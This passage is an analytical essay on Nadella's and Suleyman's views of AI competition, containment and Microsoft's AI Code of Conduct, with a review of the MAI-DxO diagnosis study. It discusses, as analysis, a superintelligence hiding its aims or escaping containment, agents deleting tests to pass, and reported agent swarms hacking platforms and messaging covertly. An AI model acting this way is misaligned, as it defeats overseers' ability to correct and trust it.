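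Dwarkesh Patel didn't think that would matter for long. He expected models to open a cell, read the formula, switch to other software and move the data across, as a human analyst can. Dylan Patel added that developers were already training models to move companies off old systems, including from Excel into proper databases. Nadella replied that an agent would still need a computer, an identity, security controls, storage for its work and a record of what it did. Microsoft already provides these for people and could sell them for every agent. Nadella expected its business of making tools for users to become "an infrastructure business in support of agents doing work."

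That is a better argument than the one about Excel's formulas. Some scaffolding makes up for a model's weaknesses, and demand for it should fall as models improve. But companies keep records, restrict access and audit decisions even when the workers are capable humans, so better models won't remove the need for tools that do this. It is unclear why Microsoft should be the company that supplies them, since a developer with a good enough agent could sell them too. Nadella accepted that some developers would try and said that Microsoft would compete with them.

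"I think the argument can be made both ways," Nadella said of the winner's curse. He named two conditions under which he would be wrong. If one model were better than all the others "with massive distance", the market would be winner-take-all, and if one model were used everywhere and kept learning from everything it saw, it would be "game set match". He didn't see that happening, because companies were using several models, as they use several kinds of database.

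### What a company should own

In 2025 Nadella said that AI models might become interchangeable. In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, an essay he published on his blog on June 14, 2026, he worried that the same would happen to everyone else's knowledge. He wrote that models can continuously absorb what people and organizations know and commoditize it.

An insurer's most experienced claims handler might spend a year correcting a model's drafts. Those corrections would contain much of what the handler knows about fraud and bad paperwork. If the model's developer can learn from them, the next version will bring the same expertise to every other insurer that pays for it. The first insurer will have lost an advantage by using a model it paid for.

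Nadella argues that every company needs two kinds of capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgment and relationships of its people. Token capital is the AI capability that the company "builds and owns". He thinks building a "learning loop" on top of whichever models the company uses matters much more than picking the best model. In this loop, the company records how its work gets done and writes private tests that measure whether a model is improving the results the company cares about. It trains models on its own records in private practice environments and keeps what it has learned in a knowledge base that people and AI can both search. Better work produces better records to train on, and the advantage compounds. He calls this loop the new intellectual property of the firm and thinks of it as "a hill climbing machine".

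He also proposes testing whether a company controls its AI by asking whether it can replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise that its system has built up. The insurer, for example, would keep the claims handler's corrections in its own tests and training data, and a new model would learn from them. This extends the winner's curse argument from the podcast seven months earlier, because Nadella now wants every company, not just software companies like Microsoft, to own its data and scaffolding.

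He followed up in July with an essay on what he calls the reverse information paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in the 1960s that it's hard to sell information, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Nadella thinks that with AI, the buyer has the problem instead. According to the news agency ANI's *Reverse Information Paradox* (2026), he argued that businesses risk handing over their know-how in order to use a model, since it can learn from their prompts, corrections and the tools they connect to it. He complained that model providers rely on fair use to learn from others while imposing restrictive terms on customers. He advised companies to keep the software that coordinates their AI work separate from any one model.

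In practice, whether a developer absorbs a customer's expertise depends on their contract. A developer that promises not to train on the customer's data, and keeps the promise, hasn't absorbed anything from it. But even if a company guards its own records perfectly, a developer can still sell the same expertise if its model learned the trade from enough less careful competitors.

Nadella also first made the norm the center of his case in the June essay. He wrote that the last thing anyone wants is a world in which companies in every sector give up value to "a few models that eat everything they see." He compared this with the first phase of globalization, when outsourcing hollowed out whole industrial economies. In his account, GDP looked fine on the surface while people lost their jobs, and the consequences are still with us. Moore (2026) also drew attention to the comparison with globalization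 in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*.

That is a problem for his view that AI should be judged by GDP. If total output could rise while entire industries emptied out, 10% growth wouldn't be enough evidence that AI was going well. Growth can show that AI is producing something, but GDP doesn't measure who gets it.

He then wrote that if only a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it," and that there is "no societal permission" for such a future. The first claim is a prediction, which extends the earlier point that governments would act to voters and everybody else, while the second is about what society should accept. The globalization example supports the second claim far better than the first, because people tolerated outsourcing for decades, and many of the factories had gone by the time the political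 reaction came.

*Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026), a blog post that reprints much of the essay, presents it as a direct attack on Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, Battelle (2026) thought Nadella was worried that the two companies were about to take everyone's business, including Microsoft's. He noted that Nadella's solution would conveniently have every firm relying on companies like Microsoft. Earlier that month, Microsoft had launched seven models of its own under the "hillclimbing machine" slogan.

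Nadella repeated the norm through the rest of June. IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026) reported his argument that a handful of companies should not dictate AI's future. A day later Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized*, described him as urging wider access to AI and benefits for society beyond a few powerful firms. At Microsoft's Build conference he had given Latent Space a version of the rule, associated with Bill Gates, that the companies building on a platform should together gain more from it than its owner does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development. According to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, Nadella replied that he supported deliberate pacing but also wanted AI governance to extend beyond a few companies.

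### From prediction to warning

Nadella was still making this prediction in October 2026, when he argued in an interview with Semafor that early success in the industry means little. The argument generalizes the Azure story and fits with the winner's curse, since a lead that others can copy isn't worth much. It is reassuring for a company that is behind, but it also applies to Microsoft's own early lead in AI coding tools, which by Dylan Patel's count had shrunk to less than a quarter of that market within a year.

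He sounded quite different a month later, at a roundtable with reporters after his keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference in San Francisco. According to The Verge's account, quoted at length by Slashdot, he said he was now "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI very seriously. He meant this in a particular sense, asking how, "at an economy level," the political economy would organize itself around AGI.

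When the conversation turned to Anthropic, which had just released more office software that competes with Microsoft's, Nadella said that most people treat this as a contest between technology firms, but "the model has no limits." It could be a healthcare or financial services company, he said, and it could take over the government. He thought that asking only which company would next gain a trillion dollars in market value was one of the strangest and narrowest views of AI. If there is only one firm, he said, "then it's over, right? For all of us." He said the reporter, too, would end up as "some affiliate of Anthropic."

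The Verge's reporter summarized this as a warning about the potential collapse of the economy and the end of democracy if one model achieved a monopoly. The closest quoted remark from Nadella is narrower. He said that in a democracy, nobody could win an election if there were only capital and no labor. He had told Patel much the same in February 2025, saying that a society in which only capital earns a return wouldn't be stable. He was talking about AI in general then, but now he linked the danger to one company owning the model.

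Two of his other positions had moved further. In November 2025 he had argued that a model developer couldn't own every category of business. A company that tried would leave no room for others to build on its models, so it would never become a successful platform, and the structure of the industry would force companies to specialize. A year later he described a model that could enter any industry. In June 2026 he had written that human capital "only becomes more valuable" as token capital grows. But at Ignite he asked what role a firm would have if a model learned everything it saw and "all of human capital collapses into token capital".

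Nadella put these as questions, and most of his sentences began with "if". He didn't say that one model would win or give odds, so nobody can say how far his expectations moved, but he did change how he talked about the possibility. In 2025 he raised it, usually because an interviewer pushed him, and explained why it was unlikely. In November 2026 he supposed that one model would win and asked what would be left.

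Nadella can consistently think a single winner is unlikely and still warn against one. The prediction and the warning are also connected, because the checks he listed in 2025 are mostly decisions that people make. Buyers have to insist on a second supplier, governments have to act, and somebody has to keep paying for open-weight models. If they relax because Nadella has told them that no one will win, his prediction becomes less likely to come true. His June essay seems to be an attempt to get businesses to do what he had earlier assumed they would do anyway.

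Nadella's argument that no single model should dominate does not support his prediction that none will. The harm one dominant model would do to companies and voters is a reason to prevent it, but very weak evidence that anyone can. To judge that, we need to know how quickly rivals catch up and whether customers can switch, and Nadella addressed neither in his Ignite remarks.

In his December essay, less than three weeks after Ignite, Nadella again described a market in which companies routinely switch models. He wrote that when a new frontier model comes out, a company can immediately run it against its own tests and perhaps adopt it. Two days later, he wrote, the company might replace it with a smaller model that does the job for less with better context.

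## Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Nine days after an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone, Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence. He explained what he meant in his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). Like Nadella, he rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He was tired of debates about capabilities and timing, and wanted people to ask what kind of AI the world wants.

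Suleyman describes the usual version of superintelligence as having an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving until it outdid people at every conceivable activity. He thinks it would be more valuable than anything we've known. He also thinks nobody knows how to guarantee that it would be safe, so he proposes building something different, which he calls humanist superintelligence.

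### A superintelligence with limits

Humanist superintelligence starts from a problem that people want solved, such as diagnosing disease, and tends to stay within one domain. Suleyman wants "real restrictions on autonomy", which presumably means a system that does bounded tasks but doesn't start long projects on its own. He also wants it to stay subordinate to people permanently, and he names no date or condition after which a trustworthy system would get more independence. If safety and progress conflict, he wants developers to put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

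This description states an aim but isn't specific enough for an engineer to build from. Suleyman doesn't say how much autonomy is too much, or how anyone would notice that a medical system had become a general one. His examples don't all fit the description either. Medicine is a domain, and energy roughly is too; he predicts that AI will help make renewable power cheap and abundant before 2040. But he also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. A companion that can teach a child fractions and talk someone through a divorce needs more or less all the abilities of a general assistant.

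In a shorter announcement the same day, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), Suleyman said the team's mission was to build the "safest, most capable systems" that keep people in control. He promised AI that would amplify human potential, not replace it. The team was hiring for pre-training, post-training, multimodal models, infrastructure and products, much as any laboratory that trains general-purpose models would. Containment, medicine and energy weren't on the list. This looks like a plan to build general models first and find domains for them later, though a hiring list is weak evidence, because post-training staff, who shape how a finished model behaves, often do much of the safety work too.

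### Containment beside alignment

Suleyman describes alignment as making a system care enough about people not to harm them, and containment as securing and controlling it. Roughly, alignment keeps a system from wanting to do much harm, and containment limits the harm it could do if it wanted to. He asks for both, and there are good reasons not to rely on either alone.

Relying on alignment alone requires developers to know a system's aims, which they mostly have to infer from how it behaves. A system could behave well in every test and still have aims nobody would like. Containment doesn't depend on judging those aims correctly. But a system cleverer than the people containing it is hard to contain, because it might find a way out they never considered, so it helps a lot if the system isn't trying to escape.

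If two safeguards each failed one time in ten and their failures were independent, both would fail together one time in a hundred. But the failures are probably connected, because a system that gets much more capable becomes better at both hiding its aims and escaping. The chance of a double failure could therefore be close to one in ten. Two safeguards are still better than one, but how much better depends on whether the same advance defeats both.

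Suleyman's main worry is that the work of containing and aligning superintelligence would never end and that everyone building it would have to do that work. A system that keeps improving changes after its developers check it, so they would have to contain and align it constantly, "in perpetuity". Every company, startup and government would have to do the same, and there would also be people who want to cause harm. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee safety. He invites rebuttals and says he may be missing something.

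Suleyman doesn't put a number on the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had estimated the chance of AI wiping out humanity at more than 10%. In September 2026 Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*, that this estimate wasn't "a helpful frame". This fits his essay, which rejects "binaries of boom and doom". But estimating a probability doesn't require choosing between boom and doom, and anyone who thinks that nobody can guarantee safety must believe the risk is above zero.

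The admission is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. A few paragraphs later, Suleyman writes that humanist superintelligence will deliver the benefits of AI without the uncontrollable risks, and that it "can't open a Pandora's Box". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it is unclear how he can promise that his is controllable.

Suleyman's answer is that a series of focused, domain-specific systems would pose less severe alignment and containment problems. This is plausible. A system with only medical knowledge would be unable to break into a computer network, and its developers could check it against a known range of cases. Suleyman hopes to avoid most of the problem he describes by building narrower systems, but he hasn't solved it. The proposal's most important claim is therefore that these systems can be narrow. If a superhuman medical system turns out to need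 a general-purpose model inside it, he will again face the question that nobody can answer.

### How MAI-DxO makes a diagnosis

Suleyman's main example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it and a new test of medical skill at Microsoft AI, and described both in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Suleyman is one of the paper's 15 authors.

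Doctors usually start with a patient's complaint, choose what to ask and which tests to order, and decide when they know enough. Most medical exams for AI instead provide all the information at the start. Nori and colleagues built a test from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, which its editors choose because they are difficult and instructive. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

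A language model acts as gatekeeper. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only when asked for it. If a requested test isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. It originally replied "Not Available", but that revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. A second model grades the proposed diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and the researchers took most test prices from a 2023 list published by a large US health system.

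MAI-DxO is scaffolding around a general-purpose model and has no medical model of its own. The same model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those conditions apart.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the current favorite and looks for evidence that would sink it.
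- Dr. Stewardship pushes for cheaper tests that would reveal as much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

They debate, and then the system asks more questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

The researchers ran MAI-DxO on one case on the day the journal published it, June 26, 2025. A 63-year-old woman had shortness of breath and swelling, with thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease, and it ordered the inexpensive blood test for it, which came back normal. It then ranked a rarer condition, Erdheim-Chester disease, first and asked for a biopsy and leg X-rays. Both showed the pattern it had predicted for that disease.

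The gatekeeper had made up all three results. It had the correct diagnosis, so its biopsy result was likely to match. The doctors in the study used the same gatekeeper, so this didn't favor the AI, but real biopsies are sometimes ambiguous or wrong.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did best among the models that the researchers tested without any scaffolding, and they used it inside MAI-DxO for their main results:

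| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 56 newest | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | all 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | all 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | all 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | all 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several runs combined | all 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

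In the most accurate setting, the researchers ran several panels independently and had another panel choose the best of their diagnoses. The cost includes every test that any panel ordered, with duplicates counted once.

In his essay, Suleyman summarizes this as 85% for MAI-DxO, against doctors who "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. But in the paper, 20% was the doctors' average, and the best of them scored 41%. The setting that reached 85.5% also cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. Suleyman could have cited a setting that was cheaper than the doctors and scored about 80%, still four times their average.

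The doctors, 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, also worked under unusual conditions. They had no time limit and spent an average of just under 12 minutes on each case. They couldn't use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. In a real clinic they would have looked things up, asked a colleague, or sent the patient to a specialist. The doctors did only the 56 newest cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

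So MAI-DxO was much better at very hard cases than a generalist working alone without references. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison would be a whole hospital team, which they didn't test. They also note that none of the patients was healthy or had a trivial illness, so they couldn't measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everybody might do well on this test but be dangerous in a family practice. They wanted trials in everyday clinics before anyone concluded that MAI-DxO helps patients.

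### Whether MAI-DxO is narrow

MAI-DxO does only one job, but nearly all its medical ability comes from o3, a general-purpose model. With a very short prompt and no scaffolding, o3 got 78.6% of the cases right. Adding MAI-DxO's simulated panel of five doctors raised that to 81.9% and cut the cost of testing by 40%, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the gain in accuracy was due to chance. Combining several runs produced a real but modest improvement in accuracy.

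The panel added an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and it helped weaker models more. Nori and colleagues think it gives those models a structure for reasoning that they struggle to maintain on their own. This suggests that the specialized panel matters less as the general model improves. That fits a wider pattern in AI research, in which general methods with more computing power have often overtaken systems that experts designed by hand for one field.

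The researchers' explanation of why the system beat doctors is also awkward for Suleyman. Medicine is too big for one person to master, so doctors become generalists or specialists. The researchers argue that frontier models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, an ability they call "polymathic". They are crediting breadth within medicine, which a model might have without being able to write software. But the study didn't show this, because o3 can write software.

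Chess engines and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, are superhuman narrow systems. AlphaFold learned from protein data and can't do anything else, so it is a better example for Suleyman than MAI-DxO. It is unclear how many other problems have a precise target and plenty of data, as protein folding does. Diagnosis involves talking to patients and weighing a messy history, and a companion for everyone would be even less like a chess engine.

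MAI-DxO does support a weaker version of the proposal, in which developers limit what a general model can do even if they can't limit what it knows. The system could only ask questions, order tests or name a disease. It had no bank account and couldn't run programs on anyone else's computer. This is a sensible kind of containment, but it lasts only as long as the people running the system keep the limits in place and the system can't get around them. Suleyman's claim that narrow systems pose less severe problems was supposed to spare him from relying on limits placed on a general system.

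By late 2026, Microsoft's own models were not obviously narrow either. The *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page from Microsoft AI lists speech and image tools alongside MAI-Thinking-1, which the company advertises for complex problems and for its results on a software-engineering test. Microsoft AI's coding model works inside GitHub Copilot.

### The Code of Conduct

Microsoft published a draft of the Code on September 14, 2026, and asked the public to comment. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Code is 37 pages long and should guide how the company develops models from 2027 on. Suleyman told Reuters that he saw it as a sort of constitution for later models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

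Under the draft, Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the Code as a failure. The last rule addresses a common problem in training. An agent asked to make software pass its tests may delete the tests. A developer who checks only whether all remaining tests pass will reward the agent, and it will learn to do this again. Counting a rule violation as failing the task removes that reward.

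The rule about communication also responds to recent events. Herrera reports that swarms of AI agents hacked online platforms and secretly communicated on message boards. People can't supervise agents whose messages they can't read. He adds that the Code sets out a chain of command, an order of priority for whose instructions a model should follow.

These rules are sensible, but they are harder to implement than to write. Training has to produce a model that is disposed never to resist shutdown. The Code is therefore mainly a plan for alignment, and its promise is only as good as the training and testing behind it. If the training fails, something outside the model has to stop the model.

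In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Hennis (2026) objects that the Code binds the models Microsoft makes but not the ones it hosts. This matters because Microsoft resells many other developers' models through Foundry, so a bank that runs another firm's model on Azure gets that firm's rules. Microsoft could hardly train its Code into a rival's model, but it chooses which models to sell and could require their developers to meet some minimum standard.

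The best-known document of this kind is the constitution Anthropic uses to shape how its model Claude behaves. The two companies agree about a good deal, and the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and stop it. But Anthropic presents this as right for the current period, when nobody can verify that an AI's values are good, and says it hopes to allow more autonomy as trust grows. Suleyman's version of human control is not temporary. Microsoft's Code starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI" and rejects the idea that AI could ever be humanity's peer, according to the developer and blogger Reece (2026), who liked what he had read of it.

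### The dispute over AI consciousness

Suleyman and Anthropic disagree most sharply about that premise. Anthropic's constitution leaves open whether Claude has some kind of well-being and might experience something like satisfaction or discomfort. The company also says it will interview models before retiring them. In June 2026 Suleyman called this approach "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*.

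He objects that such language encourages both the model and its users to take its output as a sign of an inner life. He has a strong point about evidence, because language models learn from text that people wrote and can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any. If a developer also trains a model on a document suggesting that it may feel discomfort, the model's later reports of discomfort are weak evidence that it does.

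In an August 2025 essay, Suleyman also warned of "seemingly conscious AI", systems that would show all the outward signs of consciousness without having it. He thought many people would believe these systems were conscious and campaign for their rights. He returned to the subject in *A warning about model welfare*. Model welfare is the idea that developers may owe something to the AI itself. This matters for containment because people will hesitate to switch off a system they think can suffer, and a system with bad aims could exploit that.

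Anthropic's position is that it doesn't know whether Claude is conscious. There is no agreed theory of which physical systems have experiences, so nobody can rule out that an AI might. Even a small chance justifies precautions that take little effort, such as interviewing a model before retiring it, because companies run enormous numbers of copies and a mistake would be repeated in all of them.

Suleyman could reply that the precautions do harm if they persuade millions of people that their chatbot has feelings. That is a fair concern about how to talk to the public. But Anthropic takes the possibility of feelings seriously without giving up on control, since it still tells Claude to accept being stopped. The problem of contaminated evidence also affects both sides, because a model trained to deny having feelings gives us no better evidence than one trained to wonder about them. Researchers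 would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says, perhaps from how it works inside.

In November 2026 Suleyman said that evidence could change his mind. This makes his view easier to defend, because it is then a judgment about today's systems, not a claim that no machine could ever have experiences. But it also creates a difficulty for the Code. If evidence could show that an AI has experiences, then whether the AI matters morally is partly an open factual question, and a company can't settle it by stating the answer in the first line of a document.

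Believing that people matter more than AI doesn't imply that AI doesn't matter at all. Most people think that humans matter more than dogs, and also that it's wrong to torture a dog. Microsoft could keep its premise and all its shutdown rules and still investigate whether its models have interests. But it would have to drop the rule that AI must always be subordinate, whatever anyone later learns about it. That rule settles a moral question in advance, and the people settling it own the systems.

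An AI company that does recognize its products' interests has conflicts of interest too. It might profit from customers' attachment to a model, and it could use the model's supposed wishes as an excuse for its own decisions. That is a reason to want someone other than the developers to look into the question.

### What the limits would cost

Suleyman concedes that a company that builds limited systems might lose to one that doesn't, even if limited systems are safer. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely, and he calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together.

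The limits slow some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose an agent could finish a programming job in eight hours, but has to stop every half hour for approval, and the programmer takes half an hour to respond. The job now takes almost 16 hours and keeps interrupting the programmer. In medicine, where a biopsy can take several days to come back, waiting two minutes for a doctor to sign the order makes little difference. Suleyman's favorite example is therefore one of the easiest places to keep a person in charge, and is weak evidence about software, where AI companies compete hardest.

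Limits can also help to sell a product since, as Nadella points out, somebody has to be liable for what it does. A hospital or a bank may well prefer a model limited to specific tasks and supervised by a person, because that reduces its legal risk. This incentive weakens if unlimited systems get so much better that customers accept the risk, or if a developer uses such systems in its own research, where there are no customers worried about liability.

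Microsoft is fairly well protected from this cost. If its limited models lose to bolder ones, it can rent out the computers that run them. Microsoft can therefore keep its promise more easily than a company that sold only models could, but keeping it wouldn't take the bolder models off the market.

### Suleyman and Nadella

Suleyman and Nadella both want to judge AI by what it does for people, and neither sees reaching AGI as the goal. In his essay, Suleyman cites Nadella's talk of 10% growth as the kind of boost he has in mind.

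Suleyman and Nadella described what was coming very differently. In his second interview with Patel, Nadella preferred to call AI a tool. In his essay, published the same month, Suleyman wrote that medical superintelligence would arrive within a few years and that people might fail to control full superintelligence. Nadella expected the hard part to be getting companies to change how they work, while for Suleyman it was keeping the system under control, which would get harder if AI improved quickly.

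The gap between Nadella and Suleyman narrowed in 2026, mostly because Nadella's views changed. By November he was calling himself AGI-pilled and defending the word "superintelligence". His new worry about misaligned models inside companies is close to Suleyman's concern, though on a smaller scale.

Nadella and Suleyman also both favor AI systems with limited jobs. Nadella recommends small models of this kind for routine work to reduce costs, and Suleyman considers limited systems safer. Processing Unilever's trade claims with a small tuned model would satisfy both of them.

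The two arguments lead to different choices in medicine, because a wrong diagnosis can be very expensive. Nori and colleagues estimated that running o3 cost about 15 cents a case, while the tests cost thousands of dollars. At those prices nobody would choose a weaker, safer model to save money. A hospital following Nadella's reasoning would buy the most capable model, which will probably be a general one unless somebody builds a better specialist model.

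Suleyman's forecast also conflicts with Nadella's prediction that no single developer will win. Suleyman describes a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he says he doesn't want to build. If he is right about what such a system could do, a rival that built one without his limits could gain a large enough lead to meet one of the conditions under which Nadella said his prediction would be wrong.

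## The case that one developer could pull ahead for good

In both of his interviews with Nadella, Dwarkesh Patel described ways a lead in AI could grow by itself. The precedents Nadella cites, such as cloud computing and databases, don't get much better at a customer's job just because the customer uses them. Patel thinks an advanced AI might improve by doing its work, or by helping build its successor. The best AI would then improve fastest, and rivals could stay close only by copying it faster than it pulled away.

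### A model that learns every job

A developer usually trains a model, fixes its parameters and then sells access to it. The model can read notes about earlier work, but its parameters don't change as it does more jobs. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, doesn't think notes are enough for a whole job. He imagines a student who picks up a saxophone for the first time, plays badly, and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. However long the notes get, he doubts that anyone could read them and then play well on the first try. The student lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. In August 2026, Patel still described this as something AI models would gain in the future.

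He had raised the commercial consequence with Nadella in November 2025, saying that Nadella is valuable because of the wisdom he has gained in 30 years at Microsoft. A model that learned on the job would gain experience too, and its copies could pool what they learned, which people can't do. If a developer rented out its model as an accountant to 10,000 firms, and each copy met 50 unusual cases a year, the copies would see 500,000 cases in their first year. A human accountant would see 1,500 at that rate in a 30-year career. The developer could combine the copies' lessons in one model. More firms would then want that model, and their cases would improve it further, while other copies learned law and logistics.

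Patel said this would look almost like an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves at an ever faster rate. It would also weaken Nadella's winner's curse, in which rivals copy an expensive model and undercut its developer. A copy would contain only what the model had learned by the time it was saved, while the original kept learning. Customers could still switch suppliers, but they would give up a model that knew every job for one that didn't.

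Nadella agreed that a single model in that position would be "game set match," and "you shut shop," but he denied that this would happen. He expected continual learning to bring some network effects, which are advantages that grow with the number of users. But he didn't think one model would get them in every domain, country and market segment at once.

Part of this reply is convincing, since experience with French tax returns won't help much in a Japanese hospital, and some governments will insist on keeping data at home. But the reply depends on what a model learns in one area being of little use in others. If learning accounting also makes a model better at law, a lead in a few large fields could spread to others, and a developer wouldn't need to win everywhere at once. Nadella also pointed out that several models were sharing the market for coding tools. None of them learned from its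 work in the way Patel described, so their coexistence is weak evidence about what would happen once one did.

### Whether customers would let it happen

A developer can pool only the data that customers let it use. In his 2026 essays, Nadella advises companies to keep control of their corrections and records, and a developer would learn little from companies that followed this advice.

Patel expects companies to see the danger of letting AI developers train on their sessions, but he thinks many will allow it anyway. Developers may charge less to customers who agree, much as Google gives away search, and he says new users of coding products already get such deals. Developers may also refuse to sell their best models to customers who don't agree.

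The incentives favor the developer. If one accounting firm in 10,000 refuses, the developer loses almost nothing, but that firm has a worse accountant than its competitors. So each firm may agree even if they would all prefer that none did. A trade association or a regulator could change this by setting terms for everyone.

Pooling is also hard. If a model learns separately inside each company, the developer ends up with thousands of slightly different versions. Patel concedes that merging them back into one model may be technically harder than updating each one, though he thinks developers will manage it eventually.

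Even without merging what their models learn from different customers, developers could still lock customers in. Patel notes that he can now start a programming project with one company's tool and finish it with another's. Once a model has spent months learning how an organization works, replacing it would be like firing an experienced employee and hiring an intern. Developers could then charge high prices. But several developers could do this at once, each with its own captive customers, roughly as Nadella describes in cloud computing. Patel writes of an advantage for the leading laboratories, in the plural, and expects AI models to become more varied as their experiences diverge. One model would gain everybody's experience only if its developer pooled what it learned across customers.

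The cost of running separate versions might push smaller customers toward a shared model. A model is cheaper to run when it processes many requests together. Patel cites a rough calculation that the most efficient batch for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, is more than 2,400 requests. A large company with many employees and agents could send enough requests to run its own version efficiently. Someone running one request at a time might need more than 100 times as much computing power per request.

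### Patel's doubts about his own argument

A month after the interview, Patel argued against the runaway version of his loop. In his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he said it would be "game set match" if somebody suddenly solved continual learning completely. But he expected it to come in stages, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years away. He thought a lab would release a partial version and its rivals would work out how it was done by using it.

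He also expected diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their clients, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. Earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as having more chatbot users, had done very little to reduce competition. He wasn't sure why, but thought it might be because laboratories hire one another's staff, hear rumors and reverse-engineer one another's products.

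By August 2026 he was emphasizing the advantages of being ahead. Once deployment becomes part of training, he wrote, the best model attracts more complicated work and better feedback. Delaying a release also becomes riskier. Anthropic had reportedly used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. Patel thought that such a gap would be too dangerous for a developer with continual learning, because a rival that released a worse model earlier could overtake it through experience. The advantage therefore goes to whichever developer gets a good model into wide use, which may not be the one with the best model in its laboratory.

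### When a lead widens and when copying closes it

The disagreement depends on two speeds, and an example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Two developers sell similar models, and the leader's is 10 points more capable. Customers' work improves the models by a total of 20 points a month, split in proportion to each model's usage. Equally capable models would each get half the usage, and each point of lead moves another 0.5% of the market to the leader.

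A 10-point lead therefore gives the leader 55% of the usage and the follower 45%. In the first month the leader learns 11 points and the follower 9, so the lead grows to 12. In the second month the leader has 56% of the usage, and the lead grows to 14.4. The lead keeps growing by 20% a month.

Now suppose that the follower also copies, and each month closes some fraction of the lead it faced at the start of that month. After a year, the results are very different:

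| Fraction of the lead copied each month | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Leader's share of usage after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 89 points | 95% |
| 10% | 18 points | 31 points | 66% |
| 20% | 10 points | 10 points | 55% |
| 30% | 5 points | 3 points | 51% |

A lead of any size keeps growing if learning from usage adds more to it each month than copying removes, and it eventually disappears if copying removes more. So the size of the gap between the top models today wouldn't prove Nadella right or wrong.

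The result also changes if customers refuse to share their data. If half of each developer's customers refuse, the models together learn only 10 points a month, and the lead grows by 10% a month before copying. A follower that copies 15% of the lead each month then catches up, whereas in the original example it would have fallen further behind. Patel's diminishing returns also slow the lead's growth, because a model learns less when its copies keep handling familiar cases.

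The example also assumes that customers always notice an extra point, but many wouldn't. If a model already processes trade claims well enough, as Nadella says of Unilever's, a better one won't attract that business, and the leader will gain less usage from its lead. Neither Patel nor Nadella gave figures for any of these quantities.

### AI that speeds up its developer's research

The other way to widen a lead is to use AI for AI research, which doesn't need customers' data. Nadella didn't address this when Patel raised it in February 2025.

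In the invented example, this kind of research could add another 10% a month to the lead. The follower had been catching up by copying 15% a month in a market where half the customers refused to share data, but it would then fall behind again.

In 2025, the claim that AI would speed up AI research was mostly a forecast, but there is now evidence from inside a leading laboratory. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic, conducted between August and October 2026 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this. It tentatively credited AI with about 80%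 of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

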